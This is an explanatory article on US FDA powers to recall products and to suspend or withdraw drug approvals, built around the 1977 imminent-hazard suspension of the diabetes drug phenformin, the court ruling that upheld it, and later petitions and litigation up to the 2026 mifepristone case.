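# FDA mandatory recall and imminent-hazard powers, and why they are rarely used

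## How drugs, devices and foods are taken off the US market

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, medical devices, most food, cosmetics and tobacco in the United States. A company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new drug, and the agency keeps monitoring the drug afterwards because some harms only show up once many people take it. Officials have several legal ways to remove a dangerous product from the market. They can order a recall of a device or a food. For a drug, the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), the department that includes the FDA, can find an "imminent hazard" and suspend the approval at once, as happened in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes medicine. Officials seldom use these powers. Most dangerous products leave the market because their manufacturers agree to remove them.

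### Recall, suspension and withdrawal of approval

"Recalled", "suspended" and "withdrawn" have different legal meanings, though news reports tend to use them interchangeably. To see how they differ, suppose a firm sells Ordavil, a fictional tablet for high blood pressure.

A recall is the removal or correction of a product already in distribution. Suppose the firm that makes Ordavil discovers that a faulty machine has pressed a batch at double strength, and it writes to wholesalers and pharmacies asking them to send the batch back. That is a recall. If the tablets were fine and only the leaflet was wrong, sending out new leaflets would also be a recall. Ordavil's approval doesn't change, and the firm can ship a good batch the next day. If the firm had caught the bad batch in its own warehouse, removing it would be called a "stock recovery" in federal regulations, not a recall.

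Two years later, hospitals report that patients taking Ordavil at the correct strength are dying of liver failure. The fault lies in the drug itself, so recalling one batch would achieve nothing. The Secretary finds that Ordavil is an imminent hazard to public health and suspends its approval that afternoon. The firm must immediately stop shipping the drug, but it gets a hearing soon afterwards, and the Secretary must reinstate the approval if the facts require it. The eCFR's *Suspension of approval of an abbreviated new drug application* extends the suspension to generic copies of Ordavil.

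The hearing goes badly for the firm, and the FDA ends the approval for good. This is a withdrawal of approval. (Strictly, the agency can restore even a withdrawn approval if new facts justify it.)

Suspending or withdrawing approval takes away the firm's permission to sell Ordavil, but it doesn't remove the supply already in pharmacies and homes. Getting that supply back requires a recall, so stopping a dangerous drug completely usually takes both.

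### Recall classes and the ways a recall starts

The FDA classifies each recall by how much harm the product could do. FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions* defines class I recalls as those with a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or medically reversible harm, or a remote possibility of serious harm. In class III, harm is unlikely.

*Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives an example of each class of recall. The class I recall involved heart pump catheters that pierced the wall of patients' left ventricles, and some of the patients died. The class II recall involved replacement knees and hips packed in defective bags that let in oxygen, which can wear the parts out early and might mean a second operation. The class III recall involved a breathing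 circuit with its date of manufacture printed where the expiry date should have been. The FDA also sorts devices themselves into three classes, but in the opposite order, with class III the riskiest.

GAO also distinguishes four ways in which a device recall can start. Most simply, the manufacturer finds the problem and acts on it.

Sometimes the FDA finds the problem and tells the manufacturer, which then recalls the product. The pace can vary widely. In 2022 FDA officials wrote to health care providers about reports that a silicone breathing tube could block patients' airways, and the manufacturer sent its customers a safety notice two days later. In 2023 an FDA investigator learned that a warming blanket for hypothermia patients had burned people's skin and that its maker had not reported the burns. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the recall began that December.

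If the manufacturer does nothing, the FDA can make a formal request, known as an FDA-requested recall. The agency must first conclude that the device presents a risk of illness, injury or gross consumer deception, and that public health requires it to step in. GAO describes a case in which inspectors found a manufacturer selling diagnostic devices that the FDA had never approved for the US market. The FDA asked the manufacturer to remove them in a warning letter in November 2022, then formally requested a recall in August 2023. The manufacturer started its recall later that month. A recall at the FDA's request still counts as voluntary, like one the firm initiates itself, because the firm can refuse.

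The mandatory recall is the only compulsory route. The FDA issues an order under a statute, and a firm that ignores the order breaks the law. The FDA has this power only for some products.

### The ordinary way to end a drug's approval

If the evidence against Ordavil had been worrying but not urgent, the FDA would have had to follow the normal procedure in federal law (21 U.S.C. § 355(e)).

The FDA first needs a ground for withdrawing a drug's approval. It can show that the drug is unsafe, or that new evidence, taken together with the old, means the drug is "not shown to be safe". The second is easier to prove because the FDA only has to undermine the earlier case for safety, not demonstrate actual harm. The agency can also act if there is no good evidence that the drug works, or if the firm's application contained a false statement of material fact. Poor record-keeping, inadequate manufacturing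 and misleading labels can also be grounds.

The FDA then notifies the firm that it proposes to withdraw approval and offers a hearing. A firm that wants a hearing must state which facts it disputes. If its reply raises no genuine and substantial issue of fact, the FDA may deny the hearing and decide from the written submissions, which is called summary judgment. Otherwise the FDA holds the hearing and issues an order stating its findings. If the order withdraws approval, the firm has 60 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals. The court must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and the order stays in force during the appeal unless the court decides otherwise.

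Many withdrawals are uncontested. FDA's *Process for Withdrawal of Approval of a New Animal Drug Application* notes that most withdrawals of animal drugs come at the request of a company that no longer makes or sells the product. The FDA can also seek an uncontested withdrawal when safety is the issue. Under the eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, it may tell a firm that a drug's problem is serious enough to take the drug off the market, and ask the firm to waive its hearing and remove the drug voluntarily. If the firm agrees, the FDA publishes a notice briefly summarizing both sides' views of the reasons.

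### Why the hearing matters: *Hess & Clark*

A dispute over diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic form of the hormone estrogen, shows what can happen when the FDA skips the hearing. From the 1950s, US farmers gave DES to cattle, mixed into feed or as pellets under the skin of the ear, because it made the animals gain weight faster on less feed. Because DES causes cancer, federal law allowed this use only if an approved test found no residue in the meat, and for years the test found none.

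In 1971 the Department of Agriculture tried a more sensitive method and detected small amounts of the hormone in beef livers. In June 1972 the FDA published a notice proposing to withdraw approval, mainly to set up a public hearing, but it never held one. That August it withdrew approval of the feed mixes. It kept the ear pellets approved because they released about one-thirtieth as much of the hormone, and waited for a new study using radioactive tracers. The FDA's Commissioner received the results on April 16, 1973. Eleven days later the Commissioner withdrew approval of the pellets and, in the same order, denied their manufacturers a hearing.

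Two of those manufacturers, Hess & Clark and Vineland Laboratories, went to court and won. In *Hess & Clark, Division of Rhodia, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration*, Judge Leventhal (1974) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that the FDA had used a "palpably impermissible procedure", because there were only two lawful ways to end an approval without a prior hearing. One was a finding of imminent hazard, which the Secretary had not made and the Commissioner had no power to make. The Commissioner had also said there was "no reason to believe" the pellets endangered public health. The other was summary judgment, which required the FDA to show the firms its evidence and let them answer. The June 1972 notice could not have contained the tracer results, because the study began only in October.

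The firms argued that the residues might have come from impurities in the radioactive pellets made for the study, and that what remained in the meat might be harmless. The court thought both arguments needed a hearing. Until then the approvals stood and the firms could keep selling, although Leventhal added that the Secretary could still suspend sales immediately after finding an imminent hazard.

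The FDA eventually won on the science. It published its decision after the hearing in the Federal Register (1979), the government's official journal, on September 21 of that year. The text on the legal website Justia includes a finding that the pellets did leave DES in the edible tissue of treated animals. The same appeals court upheld the ban in November 1980. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest of the ruling, *Rhone-Poulenc, Inc., Hess & Clark Division v. Food and Drug Administration* (1981), the judges accepted studies concluding that nobody could determine a safe level of DES for humans.

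The hearing kept the approvals in force for more than five years after the first ruling, though it did not save the product. Hearings are still useful despite such delays, because an agency that can act on unchallenged evidence will sometimes be wrong, and the FDA's case in 1973 rested heavily on a single new study that the manufacturers had had no chance to criticise. Congress had already provided for cases too urgent to wait through the imminent-hazard clause, which the amendment notes to the U.S. Code date to 1962 for human drugs, but to use it the Secretary has to say publicly that there is an emergency.

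### Which powers apply to which products

Most of these statutes authorize "the Secretary" to act. The FDA Commissioner usually does so instead, because HHS has delegated most of the Secretary's functions to the Commissioner, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Delegations of Authority and Organization* recorded in 2004. However, Congress barred the Secretary from delegating the imminent-hazard power over drugs, so the scientists and managers who know the drug best can recommend a suspension but not order one.

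| Product and power | Statute | Finding required | Who decides | When the hearing comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs: withdrawal of approval | 21 U.S.C. 355(e) | Drug unsafe, no longer shown to be safe or effective, or another listed ground | FDA, for the Secretary | Before the decision |
| Drugs: suspension of approval | 21 U.S.C. 355(e) | Imminent hazard to public health | The Secretary or acting Secretary only | After the suspension, on an expedited basis |
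| Controlled substances: order to stop distribution, then recall | 21 U.S.C. 360bbb–8d | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | The Secretary; for the recall, no delegate below the director of the FDA's drug centre | Within 10 days of the first order, before any recall |
| Biologics: recall of a batch, lot or other quantity | 42 U.S.C. 262(d) | Imminent or substantial hazard to public health | FDA, for the Secretary | Under the general rules for formal agency hearings (5 U.S.C. 554), with no deadline of its own |
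| Devices: order to stop distribution, then recall | 21 U.S.C. 360h(e) | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | FDA, for the Secretary | Within 10 days of the first order, before any recall |
| Food: order to stop distribution, then recall | 21 U.S.C. 350l | Reasonable probability that the food is adulterated or lacks required allergen labelling, and will cause serious harm or death | For the recall, the Secretary or the FDA Commissioner | Within 2 days of the first order, before any recall |

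Infant formula, tobacco products and cosmetics have their own recall provisions in title 21 of the US Code (sections 350a, 387h and 364g). For human tissue, the FDA relies on its communicable disease regulations.

Devices, food and controlled substances follow much the same pattern. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies*, the FDA orders a device firm to stop distribution and offers it a hearing before deciding whether to require a recall. For food, the U.S. Code also gives the company a chance to act voluntarily before any order.

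Biologics are medical products made from living material, such as vaccines and gene therapies. They need a licence, while other drugs need an approval. The U.S. Code's *Regulation of biological products* contains a recall power backed by a penalty of up to $100,000 a day, which rises with inflation. The recall order must be immediate, but it must also comply with the rules for formal hearings, which take time. The power to suspend a licence comes from FDA regulations because Congress left the details to the agency.

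The table lists no general power to order a drug recall because the FDA does not have one. Section 355(e) deals with approvals and does not require a firm to collect what it has already sold. Congress authorized recall orders for devices in 1990 and for food in 2011. In 2018 it authorized them for drugs, but only for controlled substances, which are drugs such as opioids that the government restricts because people may abuse them. The 2018 provision also preserves the Secretary's ability to request voluntary action on any drug. For an ordinary medicine, the FDA can do little more than make that request, short of going to court to have the goods seized.

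Withdrawing a product's approval does not necessarily take existing stock off the market. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Chemetron Corp. v. United States Dept. of Health, Ed. & W* (1974), the FDA withdrew approval of the feed mixes containing the cattle hormone in August 1972 but let manufacturers keep selling existing stock until January 1, 1973. With Ordavil, the Secretary could suspend the approval within hours, but if the firm then refused a recall, no FDA order could make it retrieve the bottles from pharmacies.

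## The suspension of phenformin in 1977

Phenformin is the only human drug whose approval a Secretary has suspended as an imminent hazard. Joseph Califano, Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare (HHS's name before 1980), issued the order on July 25, 1977, fifteen years after Congress created the power. A group of doctors and patients sued to keep the drug on sale, so a federal judge had to decide what the law allowed.

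### What the clause requires

Under 21 U.S.C. § 355(e), the Secretary "may" immediately suspend a drug's approval after finding "an imminent hazard to the public health", a phrase the statute does not define. The word "may" gives the Secretary a choice even after that finding, which became important in court.

The Secretary decides first and then gives the firm "prompt notice". The "expedited hearing" that follows is held under the same subsection as an ordinary withdrawal, so it addresses the usual question of whether the approval should end. The clause also bars the Secretary from delegating the power to suspend.

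Congress added the imminent-hazard clause in the drug amendments of 1962. Those amendments also broadened the grounds for an ordinary withdrawal, as a federal appeals court explained in *Pfizer Inc. v. Richardson* (1970). The clause was the exception to the rule that a hearing comes first.

Senators expected the imminent-hazard power to be used rarely. The Judiciary Committee reserved it for "the exceptional case of an emergency" that the Secretary could not correct by other means. The Senate's record for August 23, 1962 includes a warning to use it only "under the most extreme conditions and with the utmost care". Judge Corcoran quoted both passages in the phenformin ruling, *Forsham v. Califano* (1977), because the drug's defenders relied on them.

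The FDA's definition, in 21 CFR 2.5, is easier to meet. A hazard is imminent if it needs correcting immediately to prevent injury and should not continue while a hearing or other formal proceeding takes place. Officials consider the number, nature, severity and duration of the injuries they expect. They can declare the hazard "at any point in the chain of events" that may lead to harm, even if nobody has been hurt yet. If early tests had shown that Ordavil, the fictional blood pressure tablet, damaged the liver, the Secretary could have acted before anyone died.

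The senators were describing a sudden emergency, whereas the FDA's test is whether a danger can wait for a hearing. Phenformin had killed a few people every month for years, so it fit the FDA's test much better than the senators' description.

### A known danger

Phenformin is one of a family of drugs called biguanides. Doctors prescribed it to adults with what is now called type 2 diabetes who could not, or would not, eat less. It controlled their blood sugar with fewer dietary restrictions and delayed their need for insulin. Its main danger was lactic acidosis, a build-up of lactic acid in the blood that killed about half of the phenformin users who developed it.

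A report had linked phenformin to lactic acidosis by 1959, at least 18 years before the suspension, but it attracted little interest, according to NPS's *Metformin myths misunderstandings and lessons from history*, an Australian account of the biguanides. Reports of cases and deaths increased in the 1970s.

A large American trial had also produced evidence against the drug. The University Group Diabetes Program, funded by the National Institutes of Health, randomly assigned 1,027 patients to different treatments, 204 of them to phenformin. Meinert, who was deputy director of the trial's coordinating centre, recounts its history in *The trials and tribulations of the University Group Diabetes Program* (2019). The investigators stopped giving phenformin in 1971 because more patients were dying in that group than in any other, and they had no evidence that the drug prevented the complications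 of diabetes.

The trial was too small to measure the risk of lactic acidosis. Even at the highest rate the FDA later estimated, a group of 204 people would average less than one case a year.

Many diabetes specialists rejected the trial altogether. Its investigators had already dropped tolbutamide, then the leading diabetes pill, after an excess of deaths from heart disease. When they published that result in November 1970, critics formed the Committee on the Care of the Diabetic to stop the FDA from putting a warning on tolbutamide's label. They later defended phenformin too. Peter Forsham, head of endocrinology at the University of California's medical centre in San Francisco, was one of the committee's leaders, and his name is on the lawsuit.

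Evidence also came from abroad. Norway and Canada had ended sales of phenformin after cases of lactic acidosis there, and doctors had reported cases in Finland, Sweden, New Zealand and Australia. *Epidemiology of adverse drug reactions to phenformin and metformin* (Bergman, Boman and Wiholm, 1978) reviewed the reactions that doctors in Sweden had reported between 1965 and 1977, and found 51 cases of lactic acidosis with a probable or possible link to a biguanide. All but one of the patients had taken phenformin, and the other had taken metformin, a related drug.

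### From the petition to the end of sales

In October 1976 the FDA's advisory committee on hormone and metabolic drugs voted unanimously that phenformin should be taken off the market. The label changed in January 1977, but the drug stayed on sale. That April the Health Research Group, a consumer organization associated with the campaigner Ralph Nader, bypassed the FDA and petitioned Califano to use the imminent-hazard power. The table shows the number of days since that petition.

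| Date | Event | Days since the petition |
|---|---|---|
| April 22, 1977 | The Health Research Group petitions the Secretary | 0 |
| April 29 | The Secretary refers the petition to the FDA for comment | 7 |
| May 6 | The FDA's Bureau of Drugs opens ordinary withdrawal proceedings | 14 |
| May 13 | The FDA holds a public hearing on the petition | 21 |
| June 27 | The FDA Commissioner sends the Secretary a first report | 66 |
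| July 18 | The Commissioner sends a second report | 87 |
| July 25 | Califano orders the suspension | 94 |
| August 29 | Doctors and patients sue | 129 |
| October 5 | Scheduled start of the ordinary withdrawal hearing | 166 |
| October 21 | The court refuses to block the order | 182 |
| October 23 | General marketing ends | 184 |
| November 15, 1978 | The FDA Commissioner orders the final withdrawal | 572 |

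The "immediate" suspension took six months from petition to effect, and reaching the decision took about half of that time. The FDA had the petition for 80 days before it sent its second report, and Califano decided a week later. The ban on delegation seems to have caused little delay in this case, because collecting and analysing the evidence took much longer than getting the Secretary's decision.

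Califano also gave doctors and patients a 90-day grace period to change treatments, so general sales ended 18 days after the ordinary hearing was due to begin. The emergency suspension still ended them sooner than the ordinary process would have, because that process leaves a drug on sale until the FDA reaches a final decision, which came more than a year later.

### The estimate of deaths

The number of people phenformin would kill during the ordinary proceedings was central to Califano's case. The FDA's Bureau of Drugs used manufacturers' information, foreign research, studies at university medical centres and reports from individual hospitals to estimate that between 0.25 and 4 of every 1,000 users developed lactic acidosis each year. About half of them died, which meant between 0.125 and 2 deaths a year for every 1,000 users.

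About 385,000 people in the United States were taking phenformin in 1977. Multiplying that number by the Bureau's rates gives a check on the totals in Califano's order, as Corcoran summarized them.

| Quantity | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per 1,000 users a year | 0.25 | 4 |
| Deaths per 1,000 users a year | 0.125 | 2 |
| Deaths a year among 385,000 users (calculated) | 48 | 770 |
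| Deaths a month (calculated) | 4 | 64 |
| Deaths a month (order) | 4 | 60 |
| Deaths during proceedings of 6 to 12 months (calculated) | 24 | 770 |
| Deaths during proceedings of 6 to 12 months (order) | 10 | 700 |

The monthly figures agree, allowing for rounding. So does the upper total, since 60 deaths a month for twelve months is 720. The lower total does not fit, because four deaths a month for six months is 24, and the order gives 10. The Bureau may have expected doctors to stop prescribing phenformin during the proceedings. Sales had been falling since 1973, and an average of 160,000 users over the six months would give exactly 10 deaths, but this explanation is only a guess. The mismatch did not help Califano's case, because the lower figure makes the danger look smaller.

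Califano also put phenformin's death rate at 5 to 80 times that of other widely used drugs that sometimes kill people even when doctors prescribe them properly. Dividing the low estimate of phenformin's death rate by 5, or the high estimate by 80, gives about 25 deaths a year per million users of the other drugs.

The high estimate is sixteen times the low one, a wide range for a decision of this kind. A later estimate of 64 cases per 100,000 users a year falls towards the bottom of the Bureau's range. If half of those cases were fatal, about ten Americans a month were dying. The case for suspension held even at the lowest estimate, because phenformin was still five times as deadly as the comparison drugs, and the large trial had found no sign that it helped people live longer.

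### The Secretary's five criteria

Because no Secretary had used the power before, Califano had to decide how to judge whether a hazard was imminent. He considered five things:

1. how severe the harm could be while the ordinary withdrawal proceedings ran;
2. how likely the drug was to cause that harm in the meantime;
3. the risk to current patients of removing the drug at once, given the other treatments available and the steps needed to switch;
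4. how likely the ordinary proceedings were to end in withdrawal;
5. whether some other approach could protect the public.

The first two make "imminent" depend on how much harm the drug will do before the FDA can finish its ordinary proceedings, not on how suddenly the danger appeared. A slower agency can therefore justify an emergency more easily. If the FDA could have withdrawn phenformin in a month, the expected toll would have been 4 to 60 deaths, and Califano would have had a weaker argument for suspending the drug before the proceedings ended.

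The other three criteria limit the power, and none of them appears in the FDA's definition in 21 CFR 2.5. The full list resembles the test for a preliminary injunction, a court order that protects one side until a trial settles the dispute. A judge considers whether the applicant will probably win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, the burden on the other side, and the public interest. Califano similarly made a provisional judgment about phenformin before its hearing.

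Califano had strong evidence on the fourth criterion, because the advisory committee had been unanimous and the Bureau of Drugs had already begun withdrawal proceedings. The third criterion was harder to satisfy. Several diabetes clinics in major hospitals had stopped using phenformin, which suggested that patients could manage without it. But suddenly stopping a diabetes drug is also risky, and Califano accepted that a small number of patients benefited enough from phenformin to justify the danger. The order therefore included the 90-day delay and a voluntary system for supplying the drug to those patients afterwards.

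### *Forsham v. Califano*

Seven diabetes specialists and six patients taking phenformin asked the federal district court in Washington to block the order. Judge Corcoran refused on October 21, two days before general sales were due to end, and explained the decision in a memorandum dated October 25.

The plaintiffs had to show that they were likely to prove Califano's decision "arbitrary and capricious", meaning a clear error of judgment with no rational connection to the evidence. The judge therefore did not have to decide whether phenformin was too dangerous to sell. This standard favours the government, especially when experts disagree.

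The plaintiffs mainly argued that "imminent hazard" meant a crisis, and the Senate's remarks from 1962 supported them. Corcoran relied instead on two appeals court rulings about pesticides, both called *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*, from 1972 and 1975. The federal pesticide law has its own imminent-hazard provision, and the appeals court had warned against limiting it to "a concept of crisis". The court required only a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the time the proceedings could realistically be expected to take. Califano's first two criteria apply almost the same test.

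This is the most debatable part of the ruling. The senators were discussing the drug law itself, yet Corcoran left their words in a footnote and did not explain why judges' views of a pesticide law should count for more. Still, Congress chose the word "hazard" for the statute, and the clause exists to deal with harm that would happen before a hearing could end. A familiar danger can also cause such harm, such as a death from lactic acidosis in the fifth month of a hearing.

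The plaintiffs also pointed out that Califano's criteria differed from those in the FDA's regulation. Corcoran saw no substantial difference. In any case, the regulation was meant to guide the Commissioner's recommendations to the Secretary and would not necessarily bind the Secretary, who alone makes the decision.

The plaintiffs also asked how the hazard could have become imminent in July 1977 when much of the data had been available for a long time. Corcoran accepted the FDA's explanation that it had worked out the size of the risk only after re-examining the data following the May hearing. A rule against acting on old data would have been perverse, since any delay by the FDA would have ended its power to act and left patients exposed for longer. But the ruling does allow officials to declare an emergency over a danger they have tolerated for years. Corcoran also held that disagreement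 among respectable scientists did not make the decision arbitrary.

The manufacturers had argued that the new label of January 1977 would reduce the number of cases, and the plaintiffs said that Califano should have tried such milder measures first. Califano had concluded that labelling could not cut phenformin use within a reasonable time "with so many lives at stake". Corcoran thought this conclusion was reasonable if 4 to 60 people were dying each month.

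The dispute over tolbutamide shows how slow labelling can be. As Meinert recounts, the FDA outlined its proposed warning in June 1971, and a court blocked it in November 1972 at the critics' request. An appeals court lifted that injunction the following July, but the FDA did not release the final label until March 1984. Phenformin's label had at least changed by 1977, but a warning only works if doctors act on it, and Califano doubted that enough of them would in time.

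The plaintiffs added that other drugs on sale might be just as hazardous. Corcoran replied that Califano was entitled to deal with phenformin first.

Perhaps the plaintiffs' most awkward question for the government was why a drug too dangerous to leave on sale during a hearing could stay on sale for the 90-day delay, and why some patients could keep taking it afterwards. They argued that the law allowed no such arrangement. Corcoran noted that the Secretary "may" suspend an approval immediately but does not have to. He could not believe that Congress had meant to allow only an abrupt and total halt, and he called Califano's concern for an orderly changeover "eminently reasonable".

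At the Bureau's rates, three more months of ordinary use during the delay would have caused between 12 and 180 deaths. The real number was probably lower, because doctors could start moving patients to other treatments as soon as they heard about the order. Califano had to weigh those deaths against the danger of making 385,000 people with diabetes change treatment overnight. A Secretary who had to choose between an instant ban and no suspension might well have chosen no suspension, so this part of the ruling makes the power easier to use.

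Judge Corcoran found no due process violation, because the statute clearly permits suspension before a hearing. Four of the thirteen plaintiffs had testified at the public hearing in May, and three more had sent written comments. The harm to patients who would lose the drug caused him "the greatest concern", but he gave more weight to the deaths that might follow if sales continued.

The ruling was provisional. Corcoran also turned down the government's request to end the case in its favour, because the two sides still disagreed about important facts. If the plaintiffs could later show that the Bureau's figures had no foundation, the suspension might arguably have been arbitrary. The case is good evidence that a Secretary can meet the standard with uncertain numbers and disputed science, but it is weaker as legal authority because it was one trial judge's early view of who was likely to win.

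### The final withdrawal and the patients

The ordinary proceedings took longer than anyone involved had forecast, which strengthened Califano's case in hindsight. Califano had allowed six to twelve months, and Corcoran thought a final order would probably come in late 1977. The Commissioner did not order phenformin's withdrawal until November 15, 1978, almost sixteen months after the suspension order and nearly thirteen months after general sales stopped. If use had continued at its 1977 level for those thirteen months, the Bureau's monthly rates imply roughly 50 to 770 further deaths.

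The critics appealed Corcoran's ruling in January 1978. Meinert, relying on Robert Bradley, the first chair of the Committee on the Care of the Diabetic, dates the rejection of the appeal to April 10, 1979, almost five months after phenformin lost its approval.

Patients had to move to stricter diets, insulin or other pills. Public Citizen, the Health Research Group's parent organization, later acknowledged that many diabetes experts had opposed the withdrawal. *Biguanides* (Nattrass and Alberti, 1978), an editorial in *Diabetologia*, reported considerable unhappiness in the medical profession, partly because phenformin was the only biguanide sold in the United States. The main alternative pills were also under suspicion because they belonged to the same family as tolbutamide, and the FDA was still trying to add the heart warning to their labels.

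Ending general sales seems to have stopped most of the poisonings. Enia, Garozzo and Zoccali (1997), in *Lactic acidosis induced by phenformin is still a public health problem*, found only sporadic North American reports after 1977, all in patients prescribed the drug abroad. Published case reports miss many cases, but a drug killing several people a month would have been hard to overlook for twenty years. In Italy, where phenformin was still on sale, the three doctors considered it a continuing public danger.

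After the suspension, no biguanide was generally available in the United States until early 1995, when metformin went on sale with a prominent warning about lactic acidosis. By one estimate, metformin causes about 3 cases per 100,000 users a year, roughly a twentieth of phenformin's rate. French doctors were already prescribing metformin before the suspension, but phenformin's reputation probably delayed metformin's approval in the United States.

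## Requests to use the imminent-hazard power after phenformin

No Secretary appears to have suspended a human drug's approval as an imminent hazard since Califano did so in 1977. The evidence is mostly the absence of any later case, but a second suspension would be hard to miss because the manufacturer would receive notice and a hearing, and lawyers would cite the decision in the next dispute. In February 2026 a federal judge asked what the FDA could do quickly about a dangerous drug. The government replied in March, describing the suspension power but giving no example of its use. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) called such action rare.

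After 1977, campaigners petitioned secretaries several times to use the imminent-hazard power. It was at issue in court again in 2026, in a dispute over the abortion drug mifepristone.

### The Health Research Group's petitions

The Health Research Group, whose petition had led to the phenformin order, later sought the same action against several painkillers. In 1978 it petitioned against propoxyphene, an opioid sold as Darvon that was involved in many fatal overdoses. The drug stayed on sale until November 2010, when its maker, Xanodyne, withdrew it at the FDA's request after a study found that ordinary doses could disturb the heart's rhythm. In 1986 the group petitioned against piroxicam, an arthritis drug that can cause bleeding ulcers, especially in older people. That petition also failed, and American doctors can still prescribe piroxicam.

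In January 1984, between those two petitions, the group filed one against phenylbutazone and oxyphenbutazone, two related anti-inflammatory drugs. Both could cause aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells, and agranulocytosis, a severe loss of white blood cells. The FDA held a public hearing at the end of January, and Margaret Heckler, then Secretary of Health and Human Services, refused the petition on August 7. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* gives the reasoning in detail.

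The petitioners estimated that the two blood disorders killed 25.3 of every million users, based on a 1974–75 English study by a researcher named Inman. FDA staff examined five studies and agreed that Inman's had the best data. They lowered the estimate to 16 deaths per million users after adjusting for differences between the English population of the 1970s and the American population of the 1980s. They thought the American figure was probably lower still, because Americans seemed to take the drugs for shorter periods and the risk rose with long use.

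Heckler compared the FDA's estimate with the figures that Califano's department had used in 1977.

| Drug and cause of death | Death rate Heckler cited |
|---|---|
| Phenylbutazone and oxyphenbutazone: the two blood disorders | 16 per million users |
| Penicillin: severe allergic reaction | 20 per million |
| Oral contraceptives: blood clots | 10 to 30 per million users a year |
| Phenformin: lactic acidosis | 60 to 1,000 per million users |

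Califano had cited penicillin and oral contraceptives as widely used drugs with an accepted risk of death. Heckler concluded that the arthritis drugs were not an imminent hazard because their risk fell within the range found acceptable in 1977 and below the range found unacceptable. The petitioners' own figure of 25.3 would have led to the same result, since it is also within the range for oral contraceptives.

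Heckler's range for phenformin in the table is almost exactly half the 125 to 2,000 deaths per million users a year implied by the 1977 court record. Officials may have counted deaths over six months, the shortest time Califano expected the ordinary proceedings to last, or someone may have halved the figures twice to allow for patients who survived lactic acidosis. Both calculations give 62.5 to 1,000, so the figures fit either explanation. The mismatch made no difference to the decision, because 16 is far below both ranges.

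More seriously, the comparison mixes deaths per user with deaths per year of use, which differ for a drug that people take for a few weeks. It also leaves out deaths from the arthritis drugs' other side effects. When FDA staff counted all fatal reactions per million prescriptions, the two drugs ranked relatively high among anti-inflammatories, but their overall rates were not clearly different from those of the rest.

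A death rate also doesn't measure how much a drug helps patients. Penicillin cures infections that can kill, while people with arthritis could choose from a dozen other anti-inflammatory drugs, and FDA staff wanted doctors to try safer ones first. Califano had treated the comparison with other drugs as one piece of evidence, and had also asked what would happen to patients who lost phenformin. Heckler treated the death rate as nearly decisive, so a petition against a drug that kills no more often than penicillin would fail even if patients had little need for the drug.

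Heckler instead chose new labels that described the two drugs as a last resort and explained the danger to older women. Califano had rejected relabelling phenformin as too slow, but phenformin was estimated to be killing more people each month than the arthritis drugs were. The FDA said it might reconsider if doctors kept prescribing the arthritis drugs inappropriately. Norway had already banned both, and Britain and Israel were proposing tight limits, but Heckler replied that other countries applied their own legal standards. Neither drug is now sold for human use in the United States, though vets still give phenylbutazone to horses.

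### A bill to lower the threshold

Some members of Congress had wanted an easier test even before the phenformin case. In March 1976 Paul Rogers, a Florida Democrat, and nine colleagues introduced a bill in the House (copy in Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, *Drug Safety Legislation*, 1976). It would have let the Secretary suspend a drug's approval whenever this was needed to reduce or remove a "significant risk" that the drug would make patients ill, injure them or leave them without effective treatment. The firm would still have received prompt notice and an expedited hearing.

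The bill would also have let the Secretary delegate the decision to the FDA Commissioner, because it deleted the whole imminent-hazard clause, including the ban on delegating the power. Another section would have allowed the Secretary to attach conditions to a drug's approval and suspend the approval immediately if the conditions were not met, without having to find that the drug was dangerous.

The "significant risk" test in Rogers's bill would have made the case against phenylbutazone much easier to make. FDA staff thought the danger serious enough to need an immediate change in labelling, and the existence of safer drugs would have counted against phenylbutazone. Heckler could still have refused to suspend it, because the bill kept the word "may" and required the suspension to be necessary. Neither Rogers's bill nor the broader drug-law reforms that Congress debated in 1978 and 1979 became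 law.

### Mifepristone and *Louisiana v. FDA*

Mifepristone blocks a hormone that sustains pregnancy. Taken with a second drug, misoprostol, it is the most common method of abortion in the United States. The FDA approved it in 2000 with special restrictions. These now form a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a set of safety rules that the agency can attach to a risky drug.

The FDA has since relaxed those rules, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana recounts in its *Memorandum Ruling* (2026). In 2016 the agency extended the drug's use from seven weeks of pregnancy to ten, cut the required visits from three to one, and allowed nurse practitioners to prescribe it. It also stopped requiring prescribers to report complications other than deaths. In 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA stopped enforcing the rule that patients receive the drug in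 person. It abolished that rule in January 2023, and pharmacies can now mail the pills.

In July 2025 the attorneys general of 22 states asked for a full safety review of mifepristone or, failing that, its removal from the market until further tests were done. The Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the FDA Commissioner, Martin Makary, agreed in September to a review and acknowledged a "lack of adequate consideration" behind earlier changes to the rules. Louisiana, which bans almost all abortions, sued in October to bring back in-person dispensing without waiting for the review.

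At a hearing on February 24, 2026, Judge David Joseph asked whether the FDA could act immediately if its review uncovered a danger. The government replied on March 3, in the *Federal Defendants' Supplemental Brief* (2026), that Kennedy could suspend the approval as an imminent hazard, but that the FDA could issue no other "interim orders." The FDA's other powers work through the manufacturer, and their speed depends mostly on how much the manufacturer cooperates. The deadlines in the brief add up to the following times.

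| Route | Main steps | Time the law allows |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | The Secretary finds an imminent hazard | Takes effect immediately |
| New safety warning, if the firm objects | The firm replies, the two sides negotiate, the FDA issues an order, and the firm submits the new label | Up to 90 days, plus any appeal |
| New REMS rule | The FDA tells the firm to propose a change, then reviews the proposal | Normally up to 300 days, plus any dispute |

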